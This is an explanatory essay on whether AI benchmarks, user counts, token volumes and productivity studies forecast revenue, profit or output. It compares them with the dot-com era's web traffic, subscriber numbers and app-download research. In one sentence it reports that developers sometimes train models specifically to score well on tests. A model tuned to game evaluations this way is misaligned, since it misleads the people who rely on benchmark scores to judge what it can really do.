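# Which measures of AI capability predict real-world economic value

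## What would it mean for an AI measure to predict economic value?

Developers, investors and governments track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) through a few published numbers: scores on standard tests, counts of users, volumes of text processed and estimates of hours saved at work. None of these is measured in money, but all three groups read them as signs of economic value. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a statistical study of leaderboard rankings, such rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. In March 2026, China adopted an official word for the token, the unit of text that AI models process. Beijing's city government followed in September with a three-year plan for a "token economy". In Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), Liu Yong, who heads a finance institute in the city, describes the move from an economy of user visits and attention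 to an economy of tokens.

Different measures often give conflicting results. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many test scores. It also came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) rated it poor at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's expectations. Anonymous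 sources cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) partly blame the model's poor reception for the stagnation.

### Four families of measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models. Many consist of exam questions or puzzles with answers a computer can check. Economic benchmarks such as GDPx use tasks taken from paid work or modeled on it.

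Usage statistics count the people or firms that use a product. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users.

Token volumes measure how much text AI models process. A token is often only part of a word, and sellers charge for much AI use by the token. Google's models handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute from outside developers by October 2026, up 40% in three months (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). China as a whole used more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June (TechNode, 2026, *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*).

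Task-level studies measure the difference in time or quality between people who do a job with an AI tool and people who do it without one. The strongest are randomised trials, which assign the tool by chance so that researchers can attribute the difference to it.

### Kinds of economic value

"Value" covers at least five quantities, and a measure may forecast one of them and fail on the rest.

Sellers' revenue is what customers pay AI companies. Private companies mostly publicise it as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. For example, $4 billion in a month becomes a run rate of $48 billion. Forlini notes that the starting period can also be a quarter or a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its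 subscription income to a yearly projection of customers' usage. A run rate is therefore partly a forecast, so a measure that tracks it closely may be tracking an extrapolation rather than actual revenue.

Sellers' profit is the revenue left after costs, which for AI companies are mainly the cost of computing. Buyers' productivity is the extra output a firm gets from the same hours of work. Consumer surplus is the most users would pay for a product, or the least they would accept to give it up, minus what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but uses a free version gains $30 of surplus a month, while the seller gets no subscription revenue. National output is the total value of the goods and services a country produces, and it largely misses that $30. AI revenue is still tiny compared with national output. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye,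 2026) cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, which is on the order of a thousandth of the world economy.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, which its customers kept. Alphabet's growth in the same quarter varies widely with the quantity measured. Developers' traffic had grown about four and a half times from the seven billion tokens a minute that its chief executive reported a year earlier in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). Google Cloud, the division that sells AI to businesses, roughly doubled its revenue over that year. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), the group's operating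 income rose 30%, while its net income fell 24% because of losses on shares it holds in other companies. The comparison is rough because Google Cloud sells a good deal besides model access, but none of these growth rates alone measures the value that the tokens created.

"Deployed value" is economic value from AI in actual use, whether it appears as sellers' revenue, buyers' gains or benefits that users do not pay for.

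### From capability to profit

Several steps separate a model's ability to do a task from a company's profit, and value can be lost at each one. Someone has to adopt the model, use it, save time or do better work with it, and pay for it, and the payment has to exceed the seller's costs.

Even if a model can do a task, people may not pay to use it because the task is worth less than the model costs to run. Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2, and they expect this to be even more true of its successors.

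Adoption does not guarantee much use. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports, based on the group's polling, that people who use AI for work mostly still use it for only part of a task. A firm with a licence for every employee counts as a full adopter even if its employees use AI this way.

An AI system may save less time in use than its benchmark scores suggest. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models one cause: AI performance varies across tasks, and each organisation's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. Suppose a system gets 98% of routine queries right and 82% of unusual ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, it scores 90%. In an office where four queries in five are unusual, it gets about 85% right, so its error rate is about 50% higher than the benchmark implied, and staff have to check and redo more of the work. In Gans's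 model, losses in deployment exceed the benchmark's figure exactly when an organisation relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst.

Time saved with AI may never turn into a payment. Fortune describes a study, led by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, of internet browsing data from 200,000 American households. Generative AI made online chores such as travel planning, shopping and job hunting between 76% and 176% more efficient, and people spent the time saved with friends or watching television. This made them better off, which counts as consumer surplus, but it produced no extra sales for an employer.

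What customers pay may not become profit either. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 47% to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the filing for its stock-market listing. Operating expenses rose faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss primarily to expensive short-term computing contracts and also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme. Excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay, it still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

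Benchmarks sit at the start of this chain, several steps before any payment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons, apart from adoption, why scores have outrun economic impact. Test designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier models instead of human workers, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to score well on the tests. Epoch AI nevertheless hopes that a point on its index might one day translate into a sum of revenue. That would require losses along the chain to stay fairly constant from year to year, or at least to change predictably. Measures further along the chain, such as paid usage, avoid some of these losses, but they arrive later and leave less to forecast.

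### Value relevance and predictive power

Accounting researchers have long asked whether investors can learn anything about a company from nonfinancial indicators, which are reported numbers outside the financial accounts, such as visitor counts or customer satisfaction. *Recommendations on Disclosure of Nonfinancial Performance Measures* (Skinner, Schrand and colleagues, 2002), a review for a committee of the American Accounting Association, sorts this research into two approaches. Value relevance tests check for a link between an indicator and the company's share value, while predictive ability tests check for a link between the indicator today and later financial results.

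Value relevance is a statistical association with share prices after allowing for the accounting numbers. But share prices reflect investors' shared beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are well founded, as Barth, Beaver and Landsman (2000) stress in *The Relevance of Value Relevance Research*. If investors believe that users eventually become profits, they will buy shares in a company that reports more users, and the price will rise. A researcher who compares many such companies will then find a real association between user counts and share prices, even if the users never pay. To have predictive power, an indicator must also forecast later revenue, earnings or output better than their own past values do.

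On the day OpenAI's flat revenue was reported, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8%, though Nvidia's chief executive had also had a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Investors evidently treat OpenAI's run rate as news about the whole industry. But the share prices don't show whether the run rate forecasts either supplier's revenue. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that productivity gains are taking longer than expected and that markets may have to reprice. If he is right, some indicators that moved AI shares during the boom will turn out to have been value relevant but poor predictors.

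An indicator can also forecast earnings but lack value relevance because investors overlook it. Barth and colleagues describe value relevance tests as joint tests of relevance and reliability, so a failed test is hard to interpret. The indicator may not matter, or companies may measure it too loosely for investors to trust. User counts, which companies define as they like, could fail for either reason.

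### Beating a baseline

Two series that both rise steadily will correlate even if they are unrelated. For example, a hypothetical AI company's benchmark score and revenue would correlate if the score rose by ten points a year and revenue tripled each year.

| Year | Score at start of year | Revenue in the year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 110 | 3 |
| 3 | 120 | 9 |
| 4 | 130 | 27 |
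| 5 | 140 | 81 |

The correlation coefficient between capability and revenue is 0.87, where 1 means a perfect rising linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. With revenue on a logarithmic scale, where each tripling is an equal step, the coefficient is exactly 1. Even this perfect correlation doesn't show that capability drives revenue, though a chart would make it look that way. The calendar year correlates with revenue just as perfectly, and so would the price of a stamp that rose by a penny every January.

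A benchmark score is useful for predicting revenue only if it improves on a forecast from the revenue trend alone. In this example, revenue has tripled every year to reach $81 million in year 5, so the trend forecast for year 6 is $243 million. Suppose revenue only doubles, to $162 million. If the score had risen by six points before the year began, instead of its usual ten, a forecaster who had noticed that ten points go with a tripling would have predicted about $157 million. That forecast misses by $5 million, compared with $81 million for the trend forecast, so the score has predictive power, at least on the evidence of one year. If the score had risen by its usual ten points, it would have led to the same wrong forecast as the trend. The correlation on the logarithmic scale over all six years is still 0.998 in this second case, so a high correlation doesn't show that the score can forecast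 departures from the revenue trend.

AI revenue has had such departures. You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion. Anthropic's quarterly growth then fell from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's run rate went flat. A predictive measure would have moved before both the acceleration and the slowdown. You and Bye also separate growth from progress (better models) from growth from diffusion (the spread of existing models). Diffusion would keep revenue rising for a while even if capability stood still, so part of any match between scores and revenue may be due to diffusion rather than capability.

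Barth and colleagues describe a similar split between levels and changes among Australian companies, which had considerable freedom over when to revalue their assets. The revaluations were relevant but not timely, since studies found that the level of a company's revaluation reserves was associated with its share price, while changes in the reserves were only weakly associated with its share returns.

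A fair test also needs data that the analyst did not use to fit the model. AI revenue has only a few years of history and there are dozens of benchmarks, so someone who searches long enough will find one that closely matches past revenue. The analyst should therefore fit the relation on one part of the record, forecast the rest, and compare the errors with the baseline's. *One Capability or Many?* uses a similar test on benchmark scores. It covers 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, hides one benchmark at a time, and predicts the hidden scores from the others, with hypotheses and thresholds fixed before the analysis. Several underlying factors predicted the hidden economic benchmarks better than one general index did when the forecasting method was linear, but worse when it was a decision-tree method, so the result can depend on the method even when the data are hidden. A test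 of economic value would need to predict revenue, profit or output instead of benchmark scores.

The closest record of such tests is in accounting research, because companies published visitor counts, subscriber numbers and satisfaction ratings alongside audited results, and researchers could compare the two. The studies that Skinner and colleagues reviewed cover indicators such as airline performance statistics, air pollution, patents and market penetration. Interest in these indicators grew partly from an argument that a "new economy" had made ordinary accounts less informative, which also drew researchers to web traffic. The successes and failures in this research suggest six tests for an AI measure. The committee also cautioned that researchers could study only industries where the indicators were public, which raises the risk of small and self-selected samples. The same caution applies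 to research on AI measures.

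## Did web traffic predict the revenues of internet companies?

*Valuation of Internet Stocks* (Bartov, Mohanram and Seethamraju, 2002) reports that two American internet companies went public in 1994, raising less than $65 million, and 192 went public in 1999, raising more than $14 billion. It notes that the vast majority of such companies had yet to show a profit, so investors could not value them by the usual multiples of earnings, and analysts turned to web traffic. Rating firms such as Nielsen/NetRatings estimated each site's audience from a panel, in Nielsen's case about 50,000 web users, and companies issued press releases when they passed a traffic milestone.

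Researchers could check these counts against share prices within months, and they did so often. Fewer checked whether traffic forecast revenue.

### Traffic and share prices

Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2000), in *The eyeballs have it*, examined how the stock market used traffic figures alongside the limited financial statements of internet companies. They found no significant association between a company's net income and its share price. When they split net income into its parts, however, gross profit (sales minus the direct cost of what was sold) had a significant positive association with price. The difference makes sense because a young company's net income combines what it earns on sales with what it spends to grow. For example, a company that earns $10 million in gross profit and spends $40 million on advertising reports a loss of $30 million.

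They then added two traffic measures, unique visitors (how many different people came to the site) and page views (how many pages they opened). In most cases each measure explained differences in share price that net income and its parts did not. The market weighted both the accounting and the traffic figures differently for online shops than for portals (general entry pages such as Yahoo) and content and community sites.

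The University of Washington's *Stock study finds that for Internet firms popularity pays* (2000) describes similar work by Shiva Rajgopal, Suresh Kotha and Mohan Venkatachalam on 86 listed internet companies. They concluded that visitor numbers could matter more to a share price than sales or profits. For companies acquired in 1999, they calculated that traffic accounted for 77% of the price. The greeting-card site Bluemountainarts had almost no revenue but 9.2 million visitors a month, and the portal Excite paid $780 million for it, or about $85 for each monthly visitor. Rajgopal attributed the value of traffic to network effects, in which a site becomes more useful to each visitor as others add reviews, comments and content, so a large audience may be worth something even before its members buy anything.

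An acquisition price, though, reflects what the buyer expected rather than what visitors later spent. Rajgopal warned that market values would fall unless companies found a way to make money from their visitors. His example was the music shop CDNow, which, unlike Amazon, kept failing to turn heavy traffic into sales. Based on the market values in *A Rude Awakening* (Demers and Lev, 2000), CDNow lost 68% of its value between the end of 1999 and the end of May 2000, while Amazon lost 35%. Both had heavy traffic, so traffic alone would not have distinguished them.

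Researchers disagreed about how much traffic mattered compared with accounting data. Bartov and colleagues, summarizing several of these studies, conclude that traffic helped explain internet companies' market values, but that the book value of equity, together with current and expected earnings, explained more. One of those studies, by John Hand of the University of North Carolina, covered virtually every listed internet company. Demers and Lev point out that this includes businesses for which traffic has little economic role, such as security software and network equipment. The average link between traffic and value could therefore be weak across the whole group but strong among sites that depend on visitors.

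### Reach, stickiness and loyalty

Demers and Lev limited their sample to 84 companies that expected to earn money by attracting consumers to a website: online shops, portals, content and community sites, financial news and services, and other consumer services. Their method deals with a problem that arises in any field with many overlapping indicators.

Many of the traffic metrics that Nielsen/NetRatings published measured nearly the same thing. Across companies and months in 1999, the number of unique visitors and the percentage of active web users who visited had a correlation of 0.998. Time spent per person and pages viewed per person had a correlation of 0.81. A regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with each variable while holding the others fixed, works poorly with such pairs because one metric rarely moves without the other.

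Demers and Lev used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many metrics. Each metric has a loading on each factor, and a loading near 1 means the two move together almost perfectly. Unique visitors and the percentage of web users reached both had loadings of 0.97 on the first factor, which Demers and Lev called reach. Time per person and pages per person had loadings of 0.95 on the second, stickiness, meaning a site's ability to hold visitors once they arrive. They interpreted the third factor, loyalty, as the ability to bring visitors back.

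Loyalty is the least reliable of these constructs. Visits per person, the metric that defines it, has a loading of only 0.39 on loyalty but 0.73 on stickiness. Nielsen did not supply visits per person before August 1999, so Demers and Lev gave each company's earlier quarters the factor scores from its first complete quarter. As a result, some share prices from early 1999 are paired with traffic that investors had not yet seen.

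Next they estimated how each company's price-to-sales ratio depended on its traffic scores, how long its cash would last, and its main costs as a share of revenue. The ratio is the company's market value divided by one quarter's revenue. A second version added the company's alliances with other internet businesses, such as a deal for a prominent link on the portal AOL. Each year had 118 observations, one for each company in each quarter with data. In the table, "n.s." marks a coefficient that is not significant at the 5% level.

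| | 1999 | 2000 | 1999, with alliances | 2000, with alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 27.7 | 22.2 | 66.5 | 37.8 |
| Stickiness | 38.7 | 14.1 | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| Loyalty | −7.9 (n.s.) | 9.2 (n.s.) | 30.6 | 19.2 |
| Marketing spending | 41.3 | 5.8 (n.s.) | 31.3 | 5.8 (n.s.) |
| Product development spending | 112.0 | 22.1 (n.s.) | 76.8 (n.s.) | 19.2 (n.s.) |
| Number of alliances | – | – | −9.5 | −2.5 |
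| Variation explained (adjusted) | 33% | 34% | 44% | 36% |

In the first version of the model for 1999, a company with a reach score one unit higher (roughly one standard deviation) had a price-to-sales ratio about 28 points higher than an otherwise similar company. Investors paid far more per dollar of current sales for companies whose sites had large audiences. Reach and stickiness stayed significant in 2000, which Demers and Lev took as evidence against the Wall Street analysts who had begun to dismiss traffic figures. Loyalty was significant only in versions that included the alliance variables.

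The sizes of the coefficients are less reliable than their signs. The 1999 coefficient on reach rises from 27.7 to 66.5 once the model includes alliances. Companies with many alliances also had large audiences (the correlation was 0.81), so the two effects are hard to separate, and the model estimates a large positive effect for reach and a negative one for alliances.

*Stock Prices of German Internet Companies in 2000* (Trautwein and Vorstius, 2001) gives a rough check on whether the same dimensions mattered elsewhere. It uses traffic data from October 1999 to May 2000 for 16 companies on the Neuer Markt, Germany's stock exchange for young growth companies. When each measure was tested alone, visits per user (the paper's measure of loyalty) explained 62% of the variation in market value. Page views and reach each explained 40%, unique visitors 39%, and time on the site none. Total sales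 explained 32% in a somewhat larger group of similar companies.

Audience size mattered in both countries, but the American and German results reverse the order of the other two dimensions. Trautwein and Vorstius suggest that time on site failed as a predictor because their sample mixed business models, and a shopper browses for longer than someone who uses a portal to search. Their percentages are also less certain than they look. The 87 observations behind the figure for reach are repeated monthly readings from the same 16 companies, so they contain much less independent information than readings from 87 separate companies would. When Trautwein and Vorstius put all five metrics into one regression, the sign on page views changed from positive to negative.

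### What changed after the fall of spring 2000

Between February and May 2000, an index of American internet stocks fell by about 45%. The coefficients on web traffic shrank but did not collapse, which suggests that investors had not simply stopped valuing traffic. In the regression that left out alliances, the coefficient on reach fell by a fifth and the one on stickiness by almost two thirds.

The link between spending and valuation weakened more sharply. In 1999, each extra dollar of marketing per dollar of revenue went with a price-to-sales ratio 41 points higher, as if investors regarded advertising as an asset that would bring later returns. The premium for product development was even larger. In 2000, neither was statistically significant. When Demers and Lev ran the model for early 2000 alone, using prices from the end of February, the premium for product development was still sizeable,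 but with only 58 observations it just missed significance at the 5% level. The change therefore seems to have come with the fall in share prices.

Demers and Lev paid particular attention to cash because the press was warning that many internet companies would soon run out. Their measure divides a company's cash by the cash its operations generated or used up in the quarter. A company with $60 million whose operations use up $20 million a quarter scores −3 and has enough cash for three more quarters. The measure was significant in both years, and they describe it as an important driver of value.

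That reading overstates the evidence for companies that were losing money. The longer such a company's runway, the more negative its score, so a positive coefficient gives companies with longer runways lower valuations. Demers and Lev estimated a separate adjustment for cash-burning companies, which almost cancelled the main coefficient in 2000 (1.318 − 1.296 = 0.022). For these companies, there is practically no relation between runway and price in the model. The significant result mostly concerns the minority that were already generating cash.

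They then used the early-2000 model to predict which shares would fall. For each company, they calculated the gap between its actual price-to-sales ratio and the ratio the model implied. A positive gap meant the company was expensive for its traffic, costs and cash. Shares in companies with larger gaps fell further over the next quarter, with a rank correlation of −0.29 across 48 companies. The relation weakened to the 10% significance level after they controlled for the company's age, size, cash and sector. Time since the company's first share sale was a stronger predictor, and shares in recently listed companies fell most.

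The correlation is probably partly mechanical. A share that happened to be unusually expensive in February counts as overvalued in the model and also has further to fall when the ratio returns to normal, even if traffic is irrelevant. The test also measures only whether prices returned to the pattern the model described. If the whole market overpaid for reach, that overpayment would be part of the pattern.

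*The Internet Downturn*, an article in the Journal of Accounting and Economics, tested whether the fall could be explained by new disclosures, including traffic statistics, earnings reports, analysts' revisions and auditors' doubts about companies' survival. It found only modest evidence that it could. The article also considered the alternative that investors reassessed accounting information they already had.

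Investors had reacted to traffic news earlier. *Effects of Web Traffic Announcements on Firm Value* (Benbunan-Fich and Fich, 2004) is an event study of traffic milestones announced from 1996 to 2001. It compares each share's movement around the announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. Companies gained about 5% in value around the press release, whatever their business model, age or financial performance, but only in 1996 to 1999. For the median company in Demers and Lev's sample, worth $619 million at the end of 1999, a 5% gain would be about $31 million. Benbunan-Fich and Fich attribute the gains to the announcements and not to the general boom, and they stress that the outside estimates behind many traffic figures had technical and methodological flaws.

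The gains may have stopped because investors became sceptical of visitor counts, or because they learned the numbers before the press release. Demers and Lev have some evidence for the second explanation. In 1999 a site's reach in one month correlated with its share return in the next month at 0.12, which suggests that some investors were slow to react. In 2000 the correlation was 0.08 and no longer significant. Demers and Lev interpret this as the market absorbing traffic data faster. But the correlation would also have weakened if investors had begun to care less about traffic, which would fit with the weaker same-month correlations in 2000.

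Talmor and Jorion (2001), in *Value relevance of financial and non-financial information in emerging industries*, apply the theory of life-cycle stages to internet companies. A company in its first years has no record of earnings, so investors look for signs of future scale. As its accounts become more informative, outside indicators add less. Talmor and Jorion tested how the roles of traffic and accounting figures evolved in the internet industry, and found that gross profit and the actual growth of sales and gross profit were also value relevant. The American results for 2000 fit this theory only in part. As the theory would suggest, cost of sales, an accounting item, became significant that year and traffic's coefficients shrank. But traffic remained significant, and one year is a short time to observe a life cycle.

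*Internet Traffic and Portfolio Returns*, an article in the Financial Analysts Journal, found a link between website popularity and share returns. The link also held for offline companies with websites in 1999, but it disappeared for them in 2000. The suggested reason is that their online business was still too small to affect their revenue. A supermarket chain's website, for example, could be very popular without adding much to the chain's value.

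### Traffic and revenue

All these results concern what investors paid, but Wong, Trueman and Zhang (2001) studied internet companies' revenues from 1998 to 2000. They found that forecasts using estimates of traffic growth were significantly more accurate than forecasts from past revenue alone.

Web traffic was less useful for predicting revenue when analysts' forecasts were available. Wong and colleagues found that adding estimates of traffic growth to those forecasts generally did not improve predictions, either for online shops or for portals and content sites. The analysts almost always forecast too little revenue, but they followed traffic closely, so their forecasts presumably already reflected the information in the estimates.

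Past revenue growth, a much simpler measure, did improve on analysts' forecasts for portals and content sites. Analysts seem to have underestimated how far fast growth would continue, and investors made the same mistake. Shares in the sites with high past revenue growth earned higher abnormal returns (returns beyond what their risk would justify) than shares in the slower growers. Past growth did not help with online shops, possibly because their sales swing with the seasons, which makes recent growth a poor guide to the next quarter.

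Wong and colleagues also considered a hypothetical forecaster who knew the actual growth in traffic over the period to be forecast, instead of an estimate. That knowledge would have improved even on the analysts' forecasts, so traffic and revenue were more closely related than the usable forecasts suggest. Poor advance estimates of traffic and late reporting of the true figures limited those forecasts, and Wong and colleagues recommend better estimates and faster reporting.

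Rajgopal, Kotha and Venkatachalam found that, for the companies they studied, traffic explained share prices well but was only weakly associated with the level and growth of sales. They conjectured that traffic created potential for growth that had not yet appeared as revenue. The weak associations seem at first to conflict with the finding that traffic growth improved revenue forecasts.

Both results can be true because the amount of traffic and its growth are different variables. In a made-up example, three websites each keep the same revenue per visitor from one quarter to the next.

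| Site | Visitors (million) | Revenue per visitor | Revenue ($ million) | Growth in visitors | Next quarter's revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 1 | $18.00 | 18 | 40% | 25.2 |
| Greeting cards | 5 | $0.20 | 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Portal | 9 | $2.00 | 18 | 40% | 25.2 |

Across the three sites, growth in visitors predicts growth in revenue perfectly, because each site earns a steady amount from each visitor. The number of visitors has zero correlation with both revenue and revenue growth, so an analyst who compared the sites by audience size would wrongly conclude that traffic is unrelated to sales. Revenue per visitor varied much more at real sites, so traffic growth improved forecasts but did not make them precise.

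Differences in business model add to the variation in how much revenue companies earn from their traffic. An online shop earns a margin on goods, while a portal mostly sells advertising, so pooling the two hides any link between traffic and revenue within each type. Trueman and colleagues had already found that investors valued the two groups' traffic differently.

Web traffic could be only weakly associated with sales and still improve on forecasts from past revenue alone, which were crude because many internet companies had only a few quarters of accounts. It had no such advantage over analysts' forecasts. Revenue was also an unreliable measure, since some companies booked barter deals as revenue, or the full price of goods they only helped others to sell.

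Even within one company, revenue may not grow in proportion to visitors. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, roughly 20% of buyers supplied 80% of the revenue at many internet companies. On those figures, buyers in the top fifth spent 16 times as much on average as the rest. If such a company gained 10% more buyers, all of them light spenders, its revenue would rise by 2.5%. A company that bought traffic with advertising could easily end up in this position, with visitor numbers growing four times as fast as sales.

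### From visitors to profit

There is much less evidence on earnings than on revenue. In *The value relevance of network advantages*, a later version of their work, Rajgopal, Venkatachalam and Kotha (2003) found that the advantages a site gained from traffic helped explain share prices beyond what earnings and book value explained. These advantages were also positively associated with stock analysts' forecasts of earnings one and two years ahead.

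This is limited evidence that traffic was linked to profit, because the earnings are forecasts by analysts who relied heavily on traffic when they assessed internet companies. Like share prices, the forecasts may only reflect a belief that visitors would turn into profit. The analysts' revenue forecasts from the same period were nearly always too low, and their earnings forecasts may have been no more accurate.

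Researchers could hardly have tested traffic against actual profit at the time. Demers and Lev's data end in May 2000, and Wong and colleagues' data end the same year, when most of the industry was still losing money. A longer study would also have had to deal with companies that disappeared. At least six of Demers and Lev's 84 companies had already disappeared through mergers or takeovers by then, including Broadcast.com, which Yahoo bought. These companies have no separate profits to compare with their traffic, and leaving them out would limit the study to the survivors.

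*Essays on the Financial Implications of Web Traffic*, a Purdue University dissertation written after the COVID-19 shutdown, links web traffic to profit. It measures how central a company is in a network of web traffic rather than how many visitors it has. Central companies became more profitable, and peripheral ones fell short of earnings forecasts. During the shutdown, when economic activity moved online, central companies received the vast majority of the additional traffic and had significantly higher share returns. These results cannot show that an investor in 1999 could have picked the future profit-makers from visitor counts, because the measure is different and websites had by then had two decades of experience in making money from an audience.

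## When did subscriber counts and customer satisfaction predict later earnings?

Researchers in accounting and marketing have studied indicators that differ in how close they are to payment. Website visitors have made no commitment to buy, satisfied customers may buy again, subscribers pay every month until they cancel, and customers with orders on the books have signed contracts. If closeness to payment matters, subscriptions and orders should forecast earnings better than online attention does.

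Most of these researchers tested their indicators against share prices. Rajgopal, Shevlin and Venkatachalam (2001) observe in *Does the Stock Market Fully Appreciate the Implications of Leading Indicators* that very few checked whether an indicator predicted companies' later earnings. Researchers usually found a link with share prices and assumed that investors had correctly judged what the indicator implied for future profit.

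### Searches, shares and downloads

Google searches and social media posts are about as far removed from payment as web traffic is. *Demand forecasting with user-generated online information* (Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes, 2018) reviewed 61 studies that used such data to forecast outcomes such as tourist arrivals, car sales and unemployment. Researchers concluded that the data helped in 95% of the studies, but only 18% of the studies used adequate baselines. Most compared a model that included online data with the same model without them, and many left out the simple extrapolation methods that businesses commonly use.

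Schaer and colleagues reran a 2012 experiment by Choi and Varian on sales of motor vehicles and parts, and added some of the missing baselines. The table shows how far off the one-month-ahead forecasts were on average, as a percentage of actual sales. The second column covers the recession.

| Forecast | June 2005 to July 2011 | December 2007 to June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Past sales only (original baseline) | 6.34% | 8.87% |
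| Past sales and Google searches | 5.67% | 6.97% |
| Last month's figure repeated | 6.88% | 5.87% |
| Holt-Winters | 4.37% | 4.84% |

Adding Google search data cut the original model's error by about a tenth over the whole period and by about a fifth in the recession. Holt-Winters, an old method that extrapolates the level, trend and seasonal pattern of a series, did better in both periods without any outside data. The differences between the models were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that Holt-Winters is the best, but it does weaken the case that search data helped.

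Schaer and colleagues then ran two tests of their own. They forecast weekly sales of 78 video games using Google searches for their titles, and views of 63 corporate YouTube videos using the number of times people shared them on social networks. They fitted each model to a moving window of recent data, forecast the following period from information available at the time, and compared the model's errors with those of a naive forecast that repeats the last known figure.

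With 20 weeks of sales history, the search model's forecasts of the next week's game sales had errors 19% larger than the naive forecast's. With a year of history the two were about equally accurate, and at six weeks ahead the search model was 1.5% more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. The search model did worst in its earliest forecasts, 28 to 35 weeks after launch, when its errors were two-thirds larger than the naive forecast's. Searches should have helped most early in a game's life, when people look it up before buying instead of to get help with a copy they own. For daily video views, the models that used social media shares had errors at least 16% larger than the naive forecast's in every setting.

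One explanation is that people often search for a product and buy it almost immediately, so the search gives a seller no warning. Both sets of data also had sudden spikes in demand, which are hard to forecast with any method. The result covers sales and views of two kinds of product, and Schaer and colleagues don't claim it holds everywhere.

Luo and Zhang (2013), in *How Do Consumer Buzz and Traffic in Social Media Marketing*, found that a company's online reviews and web traffic, and those of its rivals, were related to its stock market value over time. They did not use sales as the outcome.

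App downloads have a better record. Chen, Liu and Wu (2024), in *Do Investors Understand the Digital Economy?*, matched downloads between 2012 and 2023 to 831 listed American companies. They used estimates from the data provider Sensor Tower because companies seldom publish their own figures. Downloads predicted the next quarter's earnings after controlling for current earnings, company size, research spending and other accounting variables. For a company of average size, 10% more downloads went with nearly $10 million more in quarterly earnings, or 2.7% of the sample average. The relation held for apps that charge users or carry advertising and for apps that do neither, such as a supermarket's loyalty app.

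Downloads also predicted the errors in stock analysts' earnings forecasts, whereas estimates of web traffic had generally failed to improve on analysts' revenue forecasts. The download result was significant only for companies whose apps had no direct way of making money, although the difference between the two groups of companies was not itself significant. Buying shares in the tenth of companies with the largest unusual rise in downloads, and betting against the tenth with the smallest, returned about 12% a year before trading costs. Chen and colleagues fitted their earnings regression to the whole period instead of forecasting unseen quarters, so the regression is a weaker test than the one on video games. The share strategy is more persuasive because it used only past downloads.

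Wong and colleagues found that web traffic estimates helped forecast revenue, which Chen and colleagues overlook when they say that the older research found no evidence that traffic predicted performance. The two groups' results are similar. Sensor Tower does not count repeat downloads by the same account, so its figures, like the traffic estimates, measure how fast an audience is growing.

### Population covered and market penetration

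Mobile phones were an early example of an industry whose financial accounts seemed uninformative. Amir and Lev (1996), in *Value-relevance of nonfinancial information*, studied independent cellular companies using two indicators. POPS is the number of people living in a company's service area, and market penetration is the share of those people who have signed up. A company that covers 10 million people with 3% penetration has 300,000 subscribers.

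When Amir and Lev tested earnings, book value and cash flow alone, these measures were largely irrelevant to share prices, while both nonfinancial indicators were highly relevant. Earnings did help to explain prices once they were combined with the nonfinancial indicators. Shevlin (1996) also stresses in *The value-relevance of nonfinancial information*, a published discussion of the study, that the accounting numbers became relevant only after the nonfinancial ones were included.

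Suppose two companies each lose $20 million a year, but one has signed up 2% of the people in its area and the other 6%. Investors will value them differently, so the loss alone explains little about their value. Among companies that have all signed up 6%, though, one that loses $5 million is probably better run than one that loses $20 million, so the loss helps explain why investors value them differently.

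Population covered is the number of customers a wireless company could have, many of whom may never become paying customers. Analysts nevertheless compared wireless companies by price per person covered, much as they compared websites by price per visitor. As Rajgopal and colleagues point out, Amir and Lev did not convert their indicators into money, which would have required knowing how covered people and subscribers turn into later earnings. Amir and Lev's study is therefore evidence about what investors paid for coverage.

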